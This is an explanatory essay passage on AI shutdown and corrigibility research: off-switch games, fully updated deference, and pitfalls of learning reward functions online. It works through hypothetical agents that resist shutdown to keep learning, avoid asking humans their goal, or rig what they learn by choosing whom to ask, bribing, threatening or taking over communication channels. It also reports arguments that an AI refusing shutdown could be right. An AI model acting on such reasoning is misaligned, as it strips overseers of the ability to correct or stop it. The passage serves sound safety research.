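The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0.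 Only the AI knows which kind it has. If the code doesn't run, both get 0. If it does, both get the following payoff:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should say no on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair's expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

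The transfer condition explains this result. If the AI has legacy code and asks, a rejection means the human has version 1.0, where this code is worth 3. The human is rational and wants exactly what the AI wants, but a rejection is still evidence in favor of the action, so the AI shouldn't defer.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is an optimal way to play in which the AI always defers. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is an optimal way to play in which it never defers. Both results hold even if neither knows everything about the situation. So an AI's uncertainty about its own goal isn't enough to make it defer. If the human is just as unsure and has no other information, the AI can act on its mean reward function without asking.

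Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. In another version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should ask about both types, for an expected payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. The human then knows that any question is about type B, and can approve the code on 1.1 and reject it on 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

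Communication solves the problem if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, because it can then always defer. In the file example, one word about the type of code would raise the payoff to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the AI slightly more possible messages, still too few to convey everything, can make it defer less. They also caution that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about, so an AI that maximizes them by avoiding shutdown could still be doing something the human wouldn't want.

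Both players in this model have the same goal. If the AI had a different goal, telling the human more could reduce deference for a simpler reason. A well-informed human would be better at stopping actions they disliked, including those that served the AI's goal.

### Inferring goals from choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add an account of how the robot learns what the human wants. In a signaling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the human's message is a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter they prefer in a risotto. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, stay with the old one or let the human decide.

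Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they find that deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain. If the human sometimes errs, uncertainty is necessary for deference but may not be enough. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Deference therefore depends on the uncertainty that an agent takes into account when it chooses. An AI that treats its best guess about its own goal as certain would not defer to a fallible human, even if that guess could easily be wrong.

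Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if asking causes some loss. A robot with no uncertainty would then never ask, even if the human was perfectly rational, and an uncertain robot would ask only if the expected benefit exceeded the loss. In the hotel example, Rob would accept a loss of up to 8 to consult Alice when it is unsure what she wants, but no more than 0.5 when it is 90% sure she would like the hotel.

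They prove that the human has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to maximize the human's utility, at least if the human's choices are free of random error. This wouldn't hold if the AI had a separate goal. A human who wanted to stop the AI for other reasons could gain by claiming that the AI's action would harm the AI's goal. An AI that understood this would give less weight to what the human said, even when it was true.

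The robot in these models assumes that the human has a single utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers a human with several values and no fixed way to weigh them. For example, the person with a box of goods for one of two charities should favor the arts charity if the weight on the arts is above about 0.44. If they have to choose repeatedly while the weight drifts between 0.4 and 0.5, they will sometimes choose one charity and sometimes the other. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat some of these choices as mistakes. If it becomes certain that the weight is 0.45, it will send the box to the arts charity without asking.

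As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human say that neither option is better. If the human is otherwise rational, the robot then never has an alternative that is clearly better than deferring. This is a weaker guarantee than in the original game, because acting at once may not be clearly worse either. The same would apply to an AI whose own goal was indeterminate. It couldn't learn the correct weights from a rejection if no weights were correct, so deferring would be permissible but might not be required.

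They suggest giving the human's shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task. A fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough. If obeying were worth 100 and each remaining task 30, the AI would shut down with three tasks left but not with four. With strict priority, no number of tasks could outweigh the instruction. An AI whose candidate goals all included this priority would obey a shutdown instruction without needing to be unsure of anything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also separates deference from uncertainty. It includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI allows oversight because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the human wants. Such methods might work for an AI with a goal of its own, but only if its designers succeeded in building in the deference.

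All versions of the off-switch game assume that the robot can't get the information it needs after bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to act.

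## Whether deference lasts once the agent can learn by itself

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues against relying on uncertainty for safety, because an agent may be able to learn about its goal without deferring to humans. An agent is fully updated once it has learned everything about its goal that the available evidence can teach, and it then has nothing to gain from what humans know. The article argues that an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown long before it is fully updated.

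### The option of staying on to learn

In an example on Arbital, an AI has three candidate goals, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that humans know which goal is right, in the sense that their behavior depends on it. If $U_2$ is right, humans acting on their own will pursue something similar enough to score fairly well under $U_2$, and likewise for the other two.

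The AI comes to favor $U_1$ and starts pursuing it, but then sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and divides its credence equally between $U_2$ and $U_3$. Suppose it has only five options. It can continue with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$, switch to $U_3$, pursue the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$, or shut down and leave the rest to the humans. Let $o$ be the best outcome it can achieve for the average, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what the humans would achieve if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The AI prefers to shut down if

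$$0.5\,U_2(o) + 0.5\,U_3(o) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

The humans can be much less capable than the AI and still achieve more, because they would work toward the right goal while the AI divided its efforts. But this depends on the goals. If $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, the AI can fill half the universe with each. Humans would probably not make that many of either, so the AI does better by ignoring the humans. Shutdown becomes more attractive if there are many dissimilar candidate goals. With a thousand equally likely products, an equal mix would contain only a thousandth as much of the right one as the AI could have made.

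Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers evidence until it can learn no more, and pursues whatever goal the evidence supports. The AI would then know the right goal, which had been the humans' advantage, and would also be more capable than they are.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose two possible goals remain, and the AI could achieve 100 under either if it knew that goal was right. If it acts now, it divides its efforts and achieves 50 under each. If it shuts down, humans achieve 60 under the right goal. If it stays on to learn, it has a 90% chance of finding out which goal is right, and otherwise it divides its efforts. Waiting and avoiding shutdown reduce what it achieves by 5%, so learning first is worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50), or 90.25. Shutting down is therefore better than acting now, but learning first is better than either.

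If acting now is worth $m$, the chance of learning is $\rho$, and a fraction $\delta$ of the value is left after waiting, then learning first is worth

$$\delta\,\big[100\rho + (1-\rho)\,m\big]$$

Changing one quantity at a time shows what the ranking depends on:

| Change to the example | Act now | Shut down | Learn first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | 90.25 | Learn first |
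| Humans achieve only 40 | 50 | 40 | 90.25 | Learn first |
| The chance of learning is 20% | 50 | 60 | 57 | Shut down |
| Waiting uses up 40% of the value | 50 | 60 | 57 | Shut down |
| Humans achieve 95 | 50 | 95 | 90.25 | Shut down |
| One outcome is worth 95 under both goals | 95 | 60 | 94.5 | Act now |

With the other numbers as in the first row, the AI stays on if its chance of learning is above about 26%, or if waiting uses up less than about 37% of the value. Humans might achieve as much as 95 by repairing and restarting the AI. An AI that trusted them to do this could prefer to shut down even though it was a much better optimizer than them.

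The risk of failure alone doesn't change the ranking. If half of all attempts to avoid shutdown fail, and the humans then achieve 60 as before, an attempt is worth about 75, still more than the 60 from shutting down. But if a failed attempt did so much damage that the humans could achieve only 20, an attempt would be worth about 55, and the AI would do better to shut down. Arbital similarly says that an AI may avoid a conflict if it would lose more by fighting than the difference between its own best outcome and the humans'.

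### Resisting before learning

The AI can act on the prospect of learning before it knows what it will learn. In the first row of the table, it expects to do better by staying on whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while its credences are still equal.

Arbital supports this with the general principle that a rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will shift. If people can foresee that an AI will want to run things without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can foresee this too, so it will behave that way from the beginning. On this argument, an AI that starts out unsure of its goal will be exactly as willing to accept shutdown as one that had its final goal from the start.

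An AI that is unsure of its goal behaves like one that already knows it only if learning the goal is likely enough and waiting uses up little enough. With a 20% chance of learning its goal, the AI in the table shuts down, although an AI that already knew its goal would compare 100 with 60 and stay on. A very advanced AI would probably meet both conditions, but a less capable one might not.

Designers might therefore try to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. Arbital replies that this would also remove the reason to defer. Shutdown is worth 60 because humans would do one thing if $U_2$ were right and another if $U_3$ were right, so an AI could learn which goal is right by watching them. If they would do the same thing either way, watching them is no use, but then their plan is fairly good under both goals. The AI could carry out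 that plan itself, or find a better one. This reply overlooks the possibility that humans reveal what they know only after the AI is off, or too slowly to be worth waiting for. But designers would have to ensure that one of these conditions held, and kept holding as the AI became more capable.

The AI may still be unsure of its utility function when no evidence is left to collect. It then acts on the average of the remaining candidates, as if it had a fixed utility function.

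### An off-switch game with many rounds

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game from one round to 100 and gives the robot two possible actions. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down.) The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the first action is bad but still knows nothing about the second, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round, and proposes the second action in the next.

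The robot can gain a lot by staying on and asking. Suppose it thinks the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. If it shuts off, it gets nothing. If it stays on and asks, it has an even chance of collecting 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, for an expected total of 49.5.

Allowing the human to say "wait" restores deference. A rational human who knew that the second action was good would say "wait" instead of "shut off", so "shut off" implies that neither action is worth taking. The robot then has no reason to stay on. This depends on the human knowing the value of every action still available and the robot trusting the human to use the two signals correctly.

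Even without the extra signal, this robot doesn't go ahead with the action the human rejected. The post suggests that this behavior may be close enough to corrigible to prevent the worst outcomes. That seems right for a robot that only waits and asks again. A robot that disabled its off switch to keep asking would be less reassuring.

### Is the AI wrong to refuse?

The researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to giving an AI uncertainty about human goals. An AI that refuses to shut down believes that humans will be better off, by their own standards, if it stays on, and Vendrov asks whether it is right. In the first row of the table, people get 90.25 if the AI stays on and 60 if they shut it down. If one of the AI's candidate goals is what people really want, and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, they should be glad that it refused.

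The belief about what humans want could be false if the AI started with the wrong candidates. Vendrov points out that the AI in Arbital's example assigns zero probability to what humans actually want. Any supporter of the approach would agree that it fails in that case, so the problem is the prior. A very capable AI might also have false beliefs, especially if developers select systems more for getting things done than for being right. Vendrov considers these serious problems, but thinks they are separate from deference.

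People may want an AI to defer to them in case the right goal is missing from the candidates it considers. Suppose they get 90.25 if the AI stays on and its candidates include the right goal, 0 if it stays on and they don't, and 60 if they shut it down. They should then shut it down unless they are at least about 66% sure that the right goal is included. The AI can't weigh this risk as they do, because it assigns zero probability to all its candidates being wrong. For example, if an AI assistant's prior rules out that Alice dislikes expensive hotels, it might conclude from her refusal of one that she is too modest to accept it.

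Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used several scenarios to show how a programmer's error in the reward function could remove the AI's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey concluded that obedience to such commands should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified, rather than the correctness of an entire prior. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach by making deference a separate part of the AI's utility function and ranking it above the task.

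The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why many of his colleagues find the objection important. They doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that would learn human values correctly, even with unlimited data. Such a procedure would need an accurate account of how people make mistakes, since what they do is often a poor guide to what they want. These researchers hoped that corrigibility would let them avoid having to write one. Fully updated deference shows that making an AI uncertain about its goals doesn't remove that need, because the AI eventually acts on whatever its learning procedure has concluded.

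Christiano adds that one could still be optimistic if that end is far away. He understands Russell to hope that cognitive science can keep up with progress in AI, so that the best available account of human values is always good enough. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. But he doesn't think uncertainty addresses the most important problems, because if an AI killed everyone, the reason would probably not be that it was unsure whether people would mind.

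Rohin Shah doesn't find the objection from fully updated deference very compelling. In his comment on michaelcohen's post, he calls a well-specified system that resists shutdown "aligned but not corrigible". Elsewhere he compares such a system to good parents, who don't comply when their angry toddler wishes them dead. He also expects the system to learn about its goal thoroughly. If it has a billion years in which to use its resources, a thousand years is only a millionth of its time. It is worth spending that long to learn one more fact about its goal if the fact has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

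Shah worries about the rule that connects observations to goals. No fact about the world determines how likely a person with given values is to say or do something, so designers have to choose the rule, and no observation can confirm that they chose well. He accepts that a small error could be disastrous, but doubts that a system would easily conclude that people don't mind being murdered. In the same exchange, michaelcohen notes that the information an agent expects to gain dwindles over time, so the agent would need a good understanding of its goal before that happens. Shah replies that a good enough understanding may suffice, since a household robot doesn't need to find the best possible cleaning schedule.

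### Russell and Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. People try to persuade it to shut down, arguing that it can't be sure of the color and that they would use a lot of the right color themselves. The AI asks what their favorite color is, and they answer red. It then kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about only a small part of what mattered to them, and one answer removed that uncertainty.

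Alexander also relays an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose organization, MIRI, raised the objection. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every alternative a probability of zero. He adds that if the designers merely left out the exact truth, and the AI maximized something that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, people would still be far better off than without the AI. Russell also thinks that staying on to observe is an action that might need permission. An AI using scarce resources or blocking a railway line couldn't assume that people would let it continue.

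Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects that more evidence won't be worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would leave the AI with an average goal far from human values. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing without letting anyone edit it. If its programmers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

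Alexander suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a mistaken model of human values that no one can correct, which fits most of their dispute. Russell's figure of 99.9% describes how well things turn out for people, so it doesn't show that a small error in the learning rule would have a small effect. But Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every feasible rule would go badly wrong, and a rule could be imperfect without leading to anything like the paperclips.

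Russell's point about permission helps only if the AI can understand why people are refusing it. They may want to shut it down because they think its whole way of learning is flawed. To accept their reasoning, the AI would have to believe that even its fully updated goal will be further from the truth than whatever humans would do without it. According to Arbital, one obstacle is that if the approaching programmers are evidence of a flaw, the AI will update on that evidence and then trust its revised conclusion. The closest parallel offered is a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will be the wrong one. No one has turned this parallel into a working design.

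### When humans are not pursuing the AI's goal

These replies all assume that the AI is trying to find out what humans want. If instead $U_2$ and $U_3$ are candidates for the AI's own goal and humans have no interest in satisfying either, the AI has no reason to defer, as in the one-round game. If what humans ordinarily do is worth 5 under either goal, the AI gets 5 by deferring and 50 by acting now, so it would not defer even if it could not learn by itself.

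Here, a low chance of learning leads the AI to act at once on the average of its candidate goals, because trying to learn first would be worth only 47.5 if it had no chance of success. When humans were pursuing the right goal, a low chance of learning led the AI to shut down instead.

The reassurance that Vendrov and Shah offer no longer applies either. If the right goal is what humans want, an AI that learns it accurately will use its power for their benefit. But if the right goal is the AI's own, accurate learning makes the AI better at pursuing something humans may not want at all. It could then be correct by its own standards to refuse to shut down, even if humans would consider the refusal disastrous.

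A request to shut down could still influence such an AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that such a request will change an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it stays on, and that agents who care little about human preferences will care little about disobeying them. An AI with its own goal might therefore comply because it expects people to use force if it refuses. This reason to comply would weaken as the AI became better able to resist.

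A fully updated AI might also value human oversight as a check on its own errors. *The Veto Variable* counts a goal as settled only if the agent thinks an override can't correct its view of the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. The AI could still make mistakes in pursuing its goal, and people might catch some of them, such as a miscalculation that would destroy a factory both sides need. But people would have no reason to point out mistakes that kept the AI from doing something they opposed.

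People could also know something about the AI's goal without having that goal themselves. For example, its builders might remember whether they gave it the goal of making paperclips or staples. The AI would then have a reason to keep them alive and willing to talk, but not a reason to let them control its off switch. Once they had told it the goal, it would no longer need them for that information.

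## Whether learning about one's own goal always pays

An agent has a reason to prepare for news about its goal only if it expects to benefit from the news. The argument from option value assumes that it does, and that its actions cannot change what the news will be. To test both assumptions, suppose an agent gives equal credence to an easy goal and a hard one. If the easy goal is right, the agent can achieve 10 by pursuing it, but if the hard goal is right, it can achieve only 1 by pursuing that. Pursuing the wrong goal achieves nothing.

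If the agent will never learn which goal is right, it should pursue the easy one, which is worth 5 in expectation. If it learns first, it can expect half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5, so it would give up as much as 0.5 to learn the answer before acting. But if the agent could choose the answer, and judged the result by whatever goal it ended up with, it would choose the easy goal and count on getting 10.

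### Working out what a goal implies

Good's theorem covers an agent waiting for evidence about which goal is right. But an agent may also not have worked out what it wants from the options in front of it. London and Mohseni model this kind of reflection as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. For example, someone values a seaside vacation at 5 but hasn't considered whether they would prefer a quiet village or a busy resort. They expect that on reflection one will turn out to be worth 8 to them and the other 2, but they can't yet say which. If they book without thinking, they are equally likely to end up with either, whereas thinking first lets them pick the one worth 8.

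In the general case, an agent splits its best option $A$ into two versions, whose values $u_1$ and $u_2$ it doesn't yet know. Let $q$ be the probability, also settled by reflection, that it would end up with the first version if it took $A$ without choosing between them. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's present value for $A$, written $U_0(A)$, equals the value it expects $A$ to have after reflection. They also assume that the agent sees some chance that the two versions differ in value. Then

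$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u_1,u_2)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2] \;=\; U_0(A)$$

because the larger of two unequal numbers is always above a weighted average of them. So reflection has strictly positive expected value if it takes no effort. If each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink, the agent should continue until the next gain would no longer cover the loss. With gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a loss of 0.5 each time, it should stop after two rounds.

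Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence won't leave an agent worse off in expectation. London and Mohseni get a strict gain because reflection gives the agent a choice it didn't have before. This assumes that the agent can carry out the version it prefers. If a travel company assigned the village or the resort at random, the vacation would still be worth 5 on average, however carefully the person thought about it. The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to want time to think and control over the details of what it does, so that it can act on what it learns.

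The assumption about present and expected values excludes an agent that expects reflection to change its tastes. Suppose the person thinks too much reflection would spoil the vacation, so that the two versions would afterward be worth 4 and −2. If the person trusts those later judgments, they already value the vacation at 1, the average of the two, and would gain by reflecting. If they see those judgments as the result of losing the ability to enjoy things, they still value the vacation at 5 and would do better not to think about it. London and Mohseni say they are modeling an agent that specifies its existing commitments more precisely, not one whose preferences are transformed.

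Learning about one's own goal can also reduce conflict, which bears on power over others. If an arborist and a baker who would have split an orange discover that they want different parts of it, each can have everything they wanted instead of half, and both payoffs double. A more general result has been proved for simple games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player refines an option, the total payoff in the best equilibrium rises in expectation, provided the players share the same beliefs and think their interests might turn out not to be exactly opposed. The result therefore doesn't apply to chess. When it applies, an agent that reflects on its goal may find that it needs less of what other people want.

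### Uncertainty about how to take risks

Jeffrey Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) considers people who are unsure how they ought to make decisions. (Jeffrey Russell is not the Stuart Russell who helped invent the off-switch game.) In one example, Rita can keep a sticker with a utility of 32, or bet it on a fair coin toss for a mug with a utility of 96. If she loses, she gets 0. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. But Rita gives equal credence to expected utility theory and to a theory that allows for risk aversion. Under the second theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The gamble is then worth 96/4 = 24, so she should keep the sticker.

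An oracle offers to tell Rita which theory is correct before she decides. If she accepts, she will gamble when expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker otherwise. Accepting therefore gives her a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/2 chance of 32.

| Rita's choice | Expected utility | Risk-averse value | Average when each theory judges only the cases where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
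| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 40 |

On both theories, asking the oracle is worse than simply gambling. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes the agent is certain that it will maximize expected utility after it learns. Rita isn't certain of this, because the oracle may tell her she shouldn't.

Russell's solution is to judge each case by the theory that is correct in that case, since expected utility theory doesn't determine what Rita should do if it is false. Asking the oracle then leads to gambling, worth 48, if expected utility theory is correct, and to keeping the sticker, worth 32, if it isn't. The average is 40, which is more than either of the other choices gives.

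But the repair gives an agent a reason to avoid learning some ordinary facts. Another of Russell's characters, Rico, is unsure about the same two theories and reasons in the repaired way. He can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble that depends on two coins. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also yields 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it yields 32 when the first coin lands tails, and either 96 or 0, depending on the second coin, when the first lands heads.

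On the risk-averse theory, the gamble has a value of 22 before either toss, so Rico should take the 23. If he first sees the coin land heads, the gamble's value rises to 24, and if he sees it land tails, it rises to 32. He would therefore gamble either way, although he now thinks that gambling is a mistake. So he should commit to the 23 without looking at the coin. He would even welcome someone taking the gamble away, which is the opposite of wanting to keep options open.

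The philosopher Lara Buchak and others had already pointed out that, under risk-averse theories, an agent should sometimes avoid free information. Russell shows that even an agent that only thinks such caution might be rational can't value learning both every fact about how to decide and every ordinary fact. He finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't know which of the two to give up.

However, the conflict comes from uncertainty about how to handle risk. Russell notes that uncertainty about how good different outcomes are doesn't have to cause it. An agent that is sure it should maximize expected utility, and is unsure only which reward function is its own, can welcome both kinds of information. The option-value argument therefore still holds for the agents it was meant to describe, but it doesn't automatically extend to an agent that is also unsure how cautious to be.

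### Judging the answer by the wrong goal

An agent that is unsure which of several ordinary reward functions is right can also make the mistake of not finding out, if it judges its future choices by its present mixture of goals. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives equal credence to a goal that rewards baking cakes and one that rewards killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which its present mixture values at 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, which the mixture values at 0.5, and an even chance of causing three deaths. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, so the agent doesn't ask.

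Dewey's formula avoids this mistake because it scores each history by the credences the agent would have at the end of it. Asking is then worth 1 if the answer is cakes and 3 if it is deaths, for an average of 2.

An agent may have a reason not to ask people what its goal is, even if it can predict their answer. Suppose it has worked out that they would tell it to bake cakes, but its credences in its possible goals stay equal unless it asks. Asking is worth 1, because it would then bake a single cake and care only about cakes. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask.

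Armstrong traces this to a failure of the principle that a rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will shift. The counterpart for goals, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", requires that the credence an agent expects to have in each goal equal its current credence, whatever it does. The agent that knew it would hear "cakes" should therefore already have been sure that its goal was cakes.

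The principle has to hold given any fact, not just on average. Suppose the agent thinks its right goal is equally likely to be making cakes or causing deaths. It can produce three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. A reliable source would tell it that the right goal is the harder one. If the agent listens, it will produce one of the right thing, which is worth 1. If it doesn't, it will produce three of the easier one, which has an expected value of 1.5. Listening leaves its expected credence in cakes at one half, which satisfies the simple principle, but the agent still prefers not to listen. Under the stronger principle, its credences given which goal is easier would already reflect what the source would say. Given that cakes are easier, for instance, it would already think that the right goal was deaths, so it would gain nothing by not listening.

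An agent that meets the stronger condition, and judges its later choices by its later credences, has no reason to avoid learning about its goal and values learning about it only as a way to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care what its goal turned out to be. Armstrong doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such an agent, and suggests the condition may be too strong to be useful.

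### Rigging and influencing what one learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into two formal properties. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability, given the complete history $h$ of what the agent did and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each goal is to be right, so that the agent can only find out which environment it is in:

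$$P(R \mid h) \;=\; \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment, and $P(R \mid \mu)$ doesn't depend on anything the agent does. A process has the weaker property of unriggability if, from any point on, the agent expects to end up with the same mean reward function whatever policy it follows.

In their main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker, which yields a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which yields 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the parents would say:

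| What the parents would say | Influenceable? | Riggable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

If the parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a goal that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, but its goal depends on whom it asks when the parents disagree. If the child knows that only the mother would say banker, it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

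Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A qualified converse also holds. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, perhaps with a larger set of possible environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and so the same optimal behavior. The construction may need odd goals. For the child with independent parents, the goal in the world where both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

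Unriggability alone is weak protection against an agent manipulating its own goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to having its opponent win. It has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it makes the change, so the process is unriggable. But if it wins only 30% of its games and can lose almost whenever it tries, it should make the change and lose on purpose. The change violates the stronger principle in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, because it alters which side the agent will want to win for a given result of the toss.

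A riggable process can even lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse under all its candidate goals. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because it will then get 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better under both the banker's goal and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For every riggable process, some relabeling of the goals makes such a choice optimal.

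They also trained simple agents in a small gridworld where a banker was rewarded for collecting money, a doctor was rewarded for collecting a stethoscope, and each step lost 0.1. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It scored 9.5, though going directly would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. Its expected score was 4.9 under its own unsettled goals but −0.1 under the doctor's goal. Fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9 under the doctor's goal.

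### Power over the answer

Each way of learning gives the agent with the easy goal and the hard goal a different motive for power. The table shows the most it would give up, assuming that the loss counts equally under both goals:

| How the agent learns and judges | What it would give up | What for |
|---|---|---|
| It will never learn | 0 | Nothing to do with the answer |
| It learns a fact it can't influence | 0.5 | Being ready for the answer |
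| It will learn, but judges the result by its present mixture of goals | 2.25 | Preventing the answer |
| It knows the answer would be "hard", but stays undecided until it asks | 4 | Preventing the answer |
| It can choose the answer, and judges the result by the goal it ends up with | 4.5 | Controlling the answer |

Suppose the right goal is written in a sealed envelope. An agent that wants to achieve that goal gains nothing by forging a note with an easy goal on it, because the forged note isn't evidence of what is in the envelope. The agent does have a reason to protect the envelope from tampering and to stay able to pursue whichever goal it contains.

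But if the designers define the agent's goal as whatever people will tell it, the agent has a reason to seek power over those people. Armstrong notes that it could choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, or phrase its questions to get the answer it wants. It could also bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and supply its own answers. An agent like this might consult people constantly without deferring to them in any useful sense.

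To remove this motive, Armstrong and colleagues propose telling an agent to pursue the goal that people *would have* written in an envelope if no one had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but this would reveal nothing about what people would have written. However, designers would have to define the process rigorously in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. So the ability to correct an agent's idea of its goal, which makes human oversight attractive, also gives the agent something to manipulate.

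The same difficulty arises when the goal is to satisfy people whose preferences the agent can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment for such cases. Each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

Designers could also make the agent indifferent to the answer. Armstrong describes an agent that receives a compensating adjustment whenever its goal changes, so it expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. In the example, the agent expects 5 before it learns. Adding 4 if the answer is "hard" and subtracting 5 if it is "easy" makes either answer worth 5. The agent then has no reason to seek, avoid or influence the answer.

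An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal has no reason to prepare for them. If such a robot starts with the average of goals A, B and C, it enters A directly even though a message is waiting at the hub, because it plans as if its present goal were permanent. Indifference therefore removes the extra incentive to seek power that comes from expecting to learn about its goal. But Armstrong warns that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and might not preserve the mechanism that updates its goal.

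When an agent cares about the answer, the value of controlling it relative to being ready for it depends on how unequal the goals' rewards are. If two equally likely goals can yield $a$ and $b$, where $a \ge b$, being ready for an honest answer is worth $b/2$, and controlling the answer adds $(a-b)/2$. With rewards of 10 and 1, control is worth nine times as much as readiness. If both goals could yield 10, readiness would be worth 5 and control nothing. In the 10-and-1 case, measuring the first goal's rewards in units ten times as large would turn its 10 into a 1, and the agent would no longer have any reason to control the answer.

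## How rival goals are put on one scale

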